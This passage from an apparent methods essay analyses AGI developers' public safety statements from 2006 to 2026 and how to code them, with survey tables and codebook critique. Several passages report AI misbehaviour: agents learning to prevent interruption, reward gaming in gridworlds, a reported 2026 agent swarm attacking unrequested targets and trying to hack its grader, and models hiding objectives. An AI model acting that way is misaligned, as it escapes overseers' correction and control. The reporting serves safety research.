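In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Shane Legg argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He founded DeepMind with two others in 2010. In a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel for the online forum LessWrong, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century. He gave a chance of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" that badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level, and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also feared that governments or large companies might panic and start an arms race.

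These were Legg's own views, and the company said little in public about its aims before Google bought it. In January 2014 the news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. The companies did not publish the board's terms or membership. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a legal agreement would give the board control of DeepMind's AGI if the company ever built it. If that is accurate, the founders had tried to limit what their new owner could do with their work, but the evidence consists of press reports about an unpublished document. A coder should record the commitment as reported, with the dates of the reports.

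DeepMind's safety research is much better documented. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford wrote that a program trained by rewards may lose reward when somebody interrupts it, and so may learn to prevent interruptions. They showed that one common training method already avoids this problem and that a small change fixes it in another. In 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI trained programs on human judgments. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better behavior, and the system derived its goal from their choices.

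Later that year Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight simple test environments. In several of them, the program's reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want, so a program can earn a high reward and still score badly. Two leading learning programs of the time failed to solve the tests satisfactorily. A 2018 blog post by DeepMind's safety team, *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into stating the right goal, keeping a system reliable under disturbance, and monitoring and controlling it in use.

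In these papers, the danger comes from well-meaning designers who give a machine the wrong goal or cannot correct it afterwards, whereas Voss and Goertzel had worried more about bad people. The papers propose technical work by researchers like those who wrote them, and none describes a result that would make DeepMind stop. Fitzgerald and colleagues did find that DeepMind researchers had set a limit on one use, pledging in 2018 not to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

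### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. In the announcement's only sentence on danger, the founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". This wording suggests both accidents and misuse, but they did not name anyone who might be responsible for either. They wanted a leading research institution that would "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and hoped OpenAI would become one. They also promised that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

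In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Sam Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google owned DeepMind by then. The public announcement does not mention Google, so a study of published texts alone would have missed this motive until the email came out in Musk's lawsuit.

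The announcement's original wording survives in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, a copy posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. In it, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". By June 2026, the version on OpenAI's own website, OpenAI (2015), *Introducing OpenAI*, ended the sentence with "as possible". The page still has its 2015 date, but a changed Twitter handle also suggests later editing. Somebody may only have been tidying up a clumsy phrase, but "safely" was the one word in the announcement that limited how widely OpenAI would share its technology. A researcher who coded only the current page would conclude that the founders had set no limit.

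OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 is much more explicit. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate ...". It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

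Few companies have promised in writing to help a competitor win, but the clause doesn't apply if the leading project is careless, which is arguably the more dangerous case, or if OpenAI itself is ahead. The Charter does not specify who decides whether a rival shares OpenAI's values or how good its chances are, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". A two-year forecast is also easy to dispute, since Voss had expected AGI by 2012 at the latest. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the commitment out of its new principles in April 2026.

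The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AI's effect on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. This committed OpenAI to staying near the front of the race it feared until the clause was triggered. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research for reasons of safety and security. By 2018 it saw openness, which it had presented in 2015 as part of the remedy for AI's risks, as a possible source of harm as well.

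### Harm, prevention and limits compared

The table compares the better-documented authors. Cycorp is missing because its record has too little on any of the three points.

| Author and date | Who or what may cause harm | Who should prevent it | Limit on the author's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss, 2006 | People with bad aims, such as an AGI built to kill | A well-meaning company and its advisors | None |
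| Goertzel, 2010–2012 | "Nasty humans" first, then AGI itself | Open developers who study early systems | A possible pause, decided later by humanity |
| Hawkins, 2014–2017 | Self-replicating technology, not intelligence | Nobody needs to | None |
| Vicarious, by 2020 | Unsafe products | The company, through industrial safety | None beyond ordinary safety standards |
| GoodAI, by 2020 | A race to AGI | Its safety team and cooperation between developers | None stated |
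| DeepMind, 2014–2019 | Machines with badly specified goals | Safety researchers and an ethics board | The board's reported powers, and a pledge on weapons |
| OpenAI, 2015 | AI "built or used incorrectly" | A nonprofit research institution | Sharing only as far as is safe, in the original wording |
| OpenAI, 2018 | A race without time for precautions | OpenAI, or a careful rival with its help | The clause on assisting a rival |

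Almost every author who saw a danger also saw their own organisation as part of the solution. If the main danger is that the wrong people will build AGI first, the obvious answer is for the right people to build it sooner. Goertzel and Pitt made this argument openly, and Altman made it to Musk in private. A company can therefore write at length about risk and conclude that it should hurry. A codebook that counts every mention of danger as caution will misclassify such texts, so it needs a separate code for what the author thinks should be done about the danger.

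Few documents from this period set real limits on the writer's own work, and each limit depended on a judgment that no outsider could check. Goertzel left it to humanity to decide on the pause later, the terms of DeepMind's board were secret, and OpenAI did not say who would decide when the Charter's clause applied.

Differences between the authors are harder to interpret, because Goertzel had thousands of words to qualify his views, while this section has only a few sentences from Vicarious and GoodAI, which the surveyors chose. An empty cell for a limit is strong evidence that the company stated none only where the whole text survives, as it does for the Charter. For a startup with one quoted web page, it may mean that nobody saved its other pages.

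## What companies have written about safety since 2020

Companies have published so much about safety since 2020 that interpreting the documents is now harder for researchers than dealing with missing pages. Researchers have to separate promises from predictions, and notice when a company starts using the same words to make a different kind of claim.

### Two plans from early 2023

Anthropic announced itself in May 2021 with $124 million from investors. It wrote on its website that large AI systems could be "unpredictable, unreliable, and opaque" and that its research would address these problems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described the founding in stronger terms, saying in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that OpenAI's leaders had not taken the risks seriously. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described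 a "Race to the Top", in which a careful and successful company pushes its rivals to copy its practices, partly by winning recruits from them. These accounts may be accurate, but researchers should code them under the years he gave them, not under 2021.

Anthropic published its first long statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, in March 2023. The company wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI to behave well reliably, and described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but preventable with a great deal of research. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and nobody should build very advanced AI, so Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence and raise the alarm.

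Anthropic did not commit to any particular finding that would establish the pessimistic case. In November 2026, Amodei still wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition has lasted more than three years, but whether it is met depends entirely on what the company believes.

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by Sam Altman, in February 2023. Altman wrote that some experts thought the risks of AGI were imaginary, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He proposed releasing a series of gradually stronger systems so that OpenAI and the public could learn from each one. Goertzel had also wanted to learn from early systems, but his were AI toddlers and game characters in a research project, while OpenAI's were products with millions of users. Altman also thought it might be important "at some point"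 for outsiders to review a system before its training began, and for leading developers to limit the growth of their computing power, but he did not say when.

In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that it now saw the arrival of AGI as one point in a continuous series rather than a single moment. The change affects how much caution its plan requires, because OpenAI had previously treated weak systems with extra care as practice for the decisive one. It now held that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from people using the current one, which made releasing the current system part of the safety plan.

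### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun of Meta did not sign it, nor did Elon Musk.

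Two months before the extinction statement, Musk had signed a more demanding open letter, in which the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign that letter, and the pause would have interrupted their work. The extinction statement does not describe how AI might cause extinction, who should prevent it or what developers should do or stop doing. A coder can therefore record extinction as the outcome, but has to leave the codes for cause and remedy blank.

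The signers were also individuals, not companies. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed, but in June 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

Talk of extinction did not increase steadily after that. Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, does not mention extinction, and the only harm it specifies is disruption to jobs. The next month Amodei published about 14,000 words on how good the world could be if AI went well.

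### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, and xAI released a draft the same month.

Most frameworks have the same conditional structure. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for that ability, tests its models against it, and lists the safeguards that a model over the threshold needs. If the company can't provide those safeguards, it withholds the model or stops training it.

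This was more precise than anything in the earlier record. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a rival depended on a forecast about that rival, whereas a framework depends on tests of the company's own model. The company still chooses the tests, usually runs them and interprets the results, and can revise the framework.

### From "it cannot" to "our safeguards prevent it"

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that within two or three years AI might be able to help many more people carry out large biological attacks. For most of that time, companies reported that their models did not yet pose this danger. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but still placed them below its threshold.

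Four companies changed their position between May and August 2025:

- **Anthropic**, on 22 May, wrote that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model.
- **OpenAI**, on 17 July, treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.
- **Google DeepMind**, in early August, reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the level at which its framework calls for an early warning.
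- **xAI**, later in August, reported that it had put filters against biological and chemical weapons on Grok 4.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they could not show that their models would be safe without safeguards, but they did not announce that the models were dangerous. Coding these announcements as either "capable" or "not capable" would misrepresent them, so the codebook needs a third code for companies that cannot rule out the danger.

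The new claim also needs different evidence. A company tests a model to show that it can't help with a weapon. If the model might help, the company has to show that two separate safeguards both work. Filters must stop people from getting dangerous answers through the company's own service, and security must stop thieves from copying the model weights, because a thief can run a stolen model without the filters.

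The evidence companies published for these claims was uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI described how their filters worked and how they had tested them. Google DeepMind disclosed very little about its filters, and xAI did not explain what its filters were. Outsiders could check even less about security, partly because describing defenses in detail helps attackers.

The change did not apply to every model from the same company. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It could not rely on filters, because users can remove them. OpenAI trained a version for harmful uses, tested it, and reported that even this version stayed below the threshold. Within three weeks, it had argued that one product was safe enough to release because of its safeguards and another because it lacked dangerous abilities. Claims of this sort should therefore be analyzed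 model by model.

### Nine developers at the end of 2025

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in late 2025. It found no explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though all three had regularly updated their research and plans. None of the eight had published a number for the highest risk of losing control it would accept. The table draws on that comparison and, for Microsoft, which the institute left out, on the company's own texts.

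| Company | Policy on dangerous capabilities | Position on controlling very advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promises to pause if safeguards fall short | Three scenarios; wants tools by 2027 that "reliably detect most model problems" |
| OpenAI | Promises to pause if safeguards fall short | Learn from each release; keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it |
| Google DeepMind | Promises to pause if safeguards fall short | Train models to behave well, and contain them in case the training fails |
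| Meta | Promises to pause if safeguards fall short | Open release makes AI safer (2024); the company must be "careful" about what it releases (2025) |
| xAI | Numerical limits for a few risks | Measure how often a model lies |
| Microsoft | Thresholds and safeguards, from February 2025 | "Humanist superintelligence" that always serves people |
| Z.ai | Promised one at Seoul | Told the institute that it was developing a strategy |
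| Alibaba | The institute found no policy on existential risk | Aims at AI that improves itself |
| DeepSeek | The institute found no policy on existential risk | None found |

A numerical limit can still be lenient. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would accept a model that lied on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. This limit is easier to check than Google DeepMind's prose, but a model could pass while lying often, and one that had learned to hide its aims might score very well.

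Google DeepMind gave the most detailed account of the problem in an April 2025 paper. Its researchers divided the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), mistakes, and structural risks that arise between many people and systems. They proposed technical defenses only for misuse and misalignment, but a reader who counted topics would credit the company with attention to all four risks.

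The Chinese rows have gaps partly because of what the institute was looking for. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the 人工智能安全承诺, usually translated as "AI Safety Commitments". These covered safety but were not about extinction, and the companies promised to test models before release, protect data and be more open about how their systems work.

The title is also hard to code because 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". Chinese companies use it for preventing data theft, censoring forbidden content and keeping AI from causing harm. A coder who always translates it as "safety" will find a lot of writing about safety in Chinese documents, but almost no talk of catastrophe. Coders therefore have to read the surrounding phrase in Chinese and choose a code before anyone translates it.

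In a Chinese-language speech in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to artificial superintelligence whose last stage is 自我迭代, or "self-iteration", in which AI improves itself and surpasses people. A year later, American executives were presenting AI self-improvement as a reason to slow down.

### The warnings of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with an OpenAI report from the day before, which argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The two positions address different questions and are compatible, since a government could order a pause.

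*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes Hassabis's July proposal for a US-led standards body to test frontier models. The body would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body before the events of September.

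On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the most detailed of the public warnings. He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the breakout at OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

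Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China.

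He thought the pause people proposed in 2023 had "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. This is a reasonable argument about research, but governments could also have used the time to write laws and set up inspections. In the same essay, he counts time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now.

Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called this a new stance for the four biggest labs and wrote that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. But Musk had signed the 2023 letter. The endorsements were very short. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis agreed with the direction but added that the details "need working through". A coder should record these as support for slowing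 down in general, not as a promise by either man's company to do so. OpenAI went further, with a spokesperson saying it had recently paused training of its most advanced models (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies were again discussing existential risk while neglecting existing dangers, such as military AI that is killing people.

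On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

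Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his first one. But an auditor checking a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator working inside it with an employee's access. In the same November essay, Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI's self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole.

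### Rules written for models

Companies also write documents that describe how their models should behave. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article by THE Journal, reports that the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

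OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the company's guidance on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight. Instructions are usually the best evidence of what a person wants, but the model also needs judgment for cases that instructions don't cover.

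Microsoft and OpenAI both want people to stay in charge. Microsoft's first concern is that people can stop the model, including when it has misunderstood them, while OpenAI's is that the model understands them properly. OpenAI's approach would make the model more useful but requires more trust in its judgment.

These documents need their own code because they give instructions to a model. A company can publish the instruction "The model must accept shutdown" without promising to shut anything down. Only tests can show whether the model obeys.

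### One company, several audiences

Anthropic has described self-improving AI differently to different audiences. In September, Amodei told the public that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that in its share filing six weeks later, Anthropic treated self-improving AI as the core of its business plan and warned that the company would lose to its rivals without it. In November, Amodei asked legislators for speed limits on it.

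The three statements can be consistent. A company that expects to lose by holding back alone has good reason to want a law that holds everyone back, and Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not hold back alone. But a coder would record caution after reading only the essay and a plan to go ahead after reading only the filing.

The grammar changes too. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, and in the passive voice. Ortutay quotes a passage in which the danger arises if AI systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy, and the clause does not identify who would allow this. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, but other passages are blunt. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that its models now do much of its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned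 ones could undermine that work. The company added that models had become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

A company's principles can also create business risks. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War responded by designating the company a risk to national security. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in the filing that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

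OpenAI has told lawmakers different things at different times. In a 2022 paper for European Union officials, which TIME later published, it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. In 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before release. By September 2026, according to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI was backing a bill that would make frontier labs admit outside evaluators. The 2022 and 2023 positions are consistent if GPT-3 was too weak to need a license, but the 2023 and 2025 positions are much harder to reconcile.

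In September 2025, DeepSeek wrote about safety for both users and researchers. In a Chinese-language explanation of its models for users, it described AI technology as neutral and warned of wrong answers and misuse. In a paper in *Nature*, its researchers gave warnings that users needed at least as much as researchers did: people could trick the R1 model into producing workable plans for making explosives, and anyone could weaken the model's protections by training it further.

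The contrast at xAI was sharper. When Reuters asked in January 2026 about sexualized images that people had made with Grok, the company replied, "Legacy Media Lies." Its parent SpaceX later had to tell investors about the matter. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that in its share filing, SpaceX disclosed regulators' inquiries into such images and warned of lawsuits, liability and "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

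## Coding documents by hand

When a company's documents contradict each other, or two sentences in the same document do, a researcher has to decide how to code them. That decision depends on what the codebook is for.

Baum and, three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted to compare every AGI project in the world, so they reduced whatever each project had published about safety to a single code. Anyone can count the codes again, but they leave out most of the detail. De and colleagues studied only three companies and kept the wording, because they wanted to know how companies use talk of safety to assign duties and claim authority. Their conclusions depend much more than the surveys' counts on who read the documents.

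### Finding the projects

For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues started from Baum's list of 45 projects. They ran keyword searches on the web and in scholarly databases, read older surveys and three years of the field's main journal and conference proceedings, and followed up any leads they found. They also used three sources that Baum had not used: suggestions from his readers, the startup database Crunchbase, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. These new sources supplied 26 of the 39 projects that were not on Baum's list. All the searches were in English.

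The 2020 count included any project that had shown activity since 2018, even if only an updated website. It included Uber AI Labs, although Uber closed it in 2020. Each project counted once, whatever its size. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, so the percentage of projects in a category doesn't measure that category's share of the work on AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that did only deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, unless building AGI was an explicitly stated goal. There were too many to examine individually, and including them all would have shown only that many people did deep learning. Experts also disagreed about whether the method could lead to AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI met the condition. The survey left out Google Brain because it focused on narrower AI, although its researchers had helped invent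 the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

The exclusion probably raised the share of projects that discussed AGI safety, because a deep-learning lab that avoided the term "AGI" had little reason to write about it. The surveyors acknowledged that the field would look very different if deep learning could produce AGI. Deep learning has since produced the most capable systems, so a survey with the same rule today would need a much better reason for it.

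### One code for each project

The codebook covers seven attributes, including a project's country, size and stated goals. For engagement on safety, it has four codes:

- *Active*: the project has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- *Moderate*: the project acknowledges the issues but has no dedicated efforts.
- *Dismissive*: the project argues that the concerns are wrong or misguided.
- *Unspecified*: the sources do not support a judgment.

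Each project gets one code. If the evidence fits more than one of the first three codes, the project gets the one highest on the list. A project that works on safety and also dismisses it is coded active, and one that acknowledges the issues and also dismisses them is coded moderate. The surveyors chose this rule because a project may accept some safety concerns and reject the ones other people raise.

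This rule is clear enough that two coders could apply it in the same way, but it leaves some dismissals uncounted. Susaro counts as active even though its founder had called the doomsday scenarios incoherent. The founder of Monad, a small American company, thought nobody needed to worry about safety if AGI was properly created. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that proper creation must include safe design, and coded Monad as moderate. They list four dismissive projects for 2020 but also write that Susaro and Monad had brushed off the risks, so at least six projects had dismissed the concern in some form.

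The boundary between active and moderate was harder to draw because the codebook does not define what counts as a dedicated effort. Cognitive Science & Solutions, another small American company, is coded as active because of a slogan, "Trustworthy AI - Explainable - Reliable – Repeatable." DeepBrainz, an Indian company, is coded as only moderate, although it wrote that AI should be "robust and reliably operate in accordance with our intended purpose". A French robotics project is active because it had studied the safety of human-robot interaction, but Microsoft's research group is unspecified because its extensive safety work concerned aircraft. Leabra, an academic project that models the brain, is listed as moderate in the survey's explanation of its corrections but as active in the project's own entry.

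A minimum standard of evidence would have settled most of these cases. The codebook could have required a named safety team, published safety research, or a described test or design feature, and ruled out slogans. It could also have specified whether safety work on today's robots counts as AGI safety work.

The surveyors made their judgments easy to check. An appendix gives the evidence and its source for most codes, and the surveyors invited readers to interpret the data for themselves.

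### What moved the numbers

Fitzgerald and colleagues used the new sources to find projects that existed in 2017 but that Baum had missed. So they compiled a longer list for 2017 and applied the 2020 coding rules to both versions.

| List | Projects | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, original search | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 29% |
| 2017, wider search | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 | 23% |
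| 2020, wider search | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 | 25% |

The share of projects active on safety falls from 29% in 2017 to 25% in 2020 if the 2017 figure comes from the original list, but rises from 23% to 25% if it comes from the longer one. The wider search added 25 projects to the 2017 list, and only three of them were active on safety. Most of the added projects were small, and small projects have usually published less on any subject. Someone who compared the original list with the 2020 results would therefore mistake a better search for a decline in attention to safety.

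The longer list is the fairer basis, but six of its projects had no public presence in 2017, and the surveyors learned of them only when their websites appeared later. Projects still hidden in 2020 are missing from the 2020 list. The rise is also tiny, from 16 active projects to 18.

Following up only Baum's 45 projects would have given a third answer. By 2020, 12 of them had become inactive. The appendix lists 13 of the remaining 33 as active on safety, or 39%. The number active on safety was also 13 in 2017, so the share rose ten points only because other projects dropped out, which is another case of survivorship bias.

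Combining two codes can also reverse a trend. The active share falls when measured from the original list, but the combined active and moderate share rises from 38% to 42%. Fitzgerald and colleagues reported that the combined share was higher than in 2017, which is correct on either list.

The same choice affects comparisons between groups. Baum had found that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. In the 2020 appendix, 9 of the 42 purely corporate projects (21%) are active, compared with 4 of the 13 purely academic ones (31%). Counting moderate projects as well puts the companies ahead again, at 45% to 38%. With only 13 academic projects, recoding one can change their share by almost eight percentage points, and one of the four active ones is Leabra, whose code is in doubt. These data can't support a firm conclusion about which group takes safety more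 seriously.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also explained why codes had changed since the first survey. They altered 46 data points across the seven attributes:

- 22 because the project itself had changed;
- 18 because the coding rules had changed;
- 6 because the first survey contained an error or oversight.

More than half of the apparent changes therefore had nothing to do with the projects. Ten of the 18 changes caused by new rules concerned project size, because Baum had estimated it informally and the new survey used staff ranges. Only four changes concerned safety, and two of those corrected oversights. The appendix marks each kind of change in a different color. Any study that codes the same companies repeatedly should also distinguish the kinds of change, and should apply its latest rules to the old documents before reporting a trend.

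### What to do about silence

The largest group in the 2020 survey, 38 of 72 projects, has no code for its view of safety. How these projects are treated affects the share counted as active on safety more than any of the disputed codes does. The share is 25% if all 38 are assumed to be inactive, 53% (18 of 34) if they are left out, and 78% if all of them were working on safety without publishing anything about it. The 78% figure is implausible, but the documents don't rule it out.

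The surveyors treated missing information differently for different attributes. If they found no code online and no offer to provide it, they recorded the project as not open-source, which is reasonable because being open-source means making the code available. For military connections, they recorded "no" only when a project stated that it had none, which left 61 of the 72 projects unspecified. Baum had also accepted "no" when he could search an entire project and found nothing, but Fitzgerald and colleagues dropped that option because such a search was too difficult.

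They gave a separate code to projects that had published nothing about safety. They acknowledged that public data might overstate the neglect of safety, yet called the results "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect". That conclusion is fair for what the projects published, but the results are much weaker evidence of what the projects did.

Some projects coded "unspecified" had made relevant statements that were hard to classify. Baidu's former chief scientist said that the company took safety seriously and that fears of killer robots were "overblown", but Baidu is coded "unspecified" because he was not talking about AGI. The leader of Sigma, an academic project, had questioned whether superhuman general intelligence was possible. The surveyors thought he hinted at being dismissive, but they coded Sigma "unspecified" rather than "dismissive".

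A coder who misses a document can also wrongly record a project as having written nothing about safety. In the first survey, Baum coded Leabra as unspecified because he had overlooked a paper on making brain-like AGI safer.

A codebook should have separate codes for a document that does not raise a topic, a document whose position on it is unclear, and a search that found no relevant document. The reliability of the last code depends on the quality of the search, so the researcher has to record where and when they searched.

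### Reading three companies closely

De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method for studying how language makes some arrangements of power seem normal or legitimate. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic based on chatbot market share, and dropped Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers.

They used Google in a private browsing window to search each company's website for pages with at least one of their seven keywords, and took the top 25 results. They then removed duplicates, broken pages, marketing and texts by outsiders. They finished with 75 documents, exactly three times 25, so they presumably replaced the ones they removed, but they do not explain how. The corpus contains 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents.

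A search engine's ranking is a poor substitute for a random sample. Google does not publish its ranking formula and changes it often, so nobody can repeat the search and expect the same pages. The top results probably favor pages that many people visit or link to. The corpus also mixes OpenAI's 2018 Charter with texts from 2025, so it cannot show how the companies' language changed. De and colleagues partly made up for this by publishing the documents and the codebook, so others can recode the same texts.

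To build the codebook, the first author read a random selection of documents, drafted codes for their content, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", and revised them with the second author. Both then independently coded five more random documents from each company and refined the codes, and they repeated this step twice. The first author then coded the full set alone.

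During this work, she and the second author developed more codes for how the companies wrote, such as "Metaphors" and "Cautious Innovation". Finally, the team compared the codes across all the documents and looked for what the companies left out as well as what they said. The team published no figure for how often the two coders agreed, and neither did the people who surveyed AGI projects.

Most usefully, De and colleagues found a lot of "responsibility" in the documents, meaning a duty to prevent future harm, but little "accountability", meaning an obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity and described testing models before release. Google wrote that companies were "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", but also expected users not to trust AI too much and governments to give more specific guidance. With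 so many parties sharing the duty to prevent harm, it was unclear from the documents who would face consequences if prevention failed.

Counting words would not show that Google supported accountability in general but was wary of one of the main ways to enforce it. A reader has to compare two documents to notice this. In one, Google promises to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation". A search for "accountability" would count that sentence as a success, even though it doesn't identify anyone who must answer for anything. In the other, Google advises governments to be cautious about new liability rules, because the wrong ones "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety".

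The surveyors' four codes would miss it too, because all three companies have dedicated safety teams and would get the same code, "active".

Close reading also reveals comparisons. Anthropic likened AI testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. De and colleagues think such comparisons make AI seem both dangerous and manageable, and support the companies' authority to manage it. But governments license nuclear plants and certify aircraft, so the comparison could equally support strict outside control. Anthropic also wanted regulation, but asked for rules "as surgical as possible".

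This kind of reading can't establish how common a pattern is. De and colleagues write that companies "frequently" emphasized shared responsibility, but they do not report in how many of the 75 documents, or whether one company did so more than the others. Companies also usually state who pays for harm in contracts and terms of service rather than in blog posts, so the gap may be smaller in a corpus that includes contracts and terms.

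Hand coding also cannot establish why a company chose its words. OpenAI wrote that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. De and colleagues argue that emphasizing unpredictability gives companies leeway for failures. It may, but the statement is also true, and a company that claimed to foresee everything would deserve harsher criticism. If researchers would have counted either an admission of uncertainty or a denial of it against the company, we learn little about the company from that interpretation. An interpretation is more convincing when researchers decide beforehand what wording would prove them wrong.

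De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings do not generalize and that public documents do not show how companies work internally. They suggest interviews with developers and users, surveys, and quantitative analysis of text. Their distinction between preventing harm and answering for it is still useful because other researchers can code documents for it and count the results.

### A codebook for one passage

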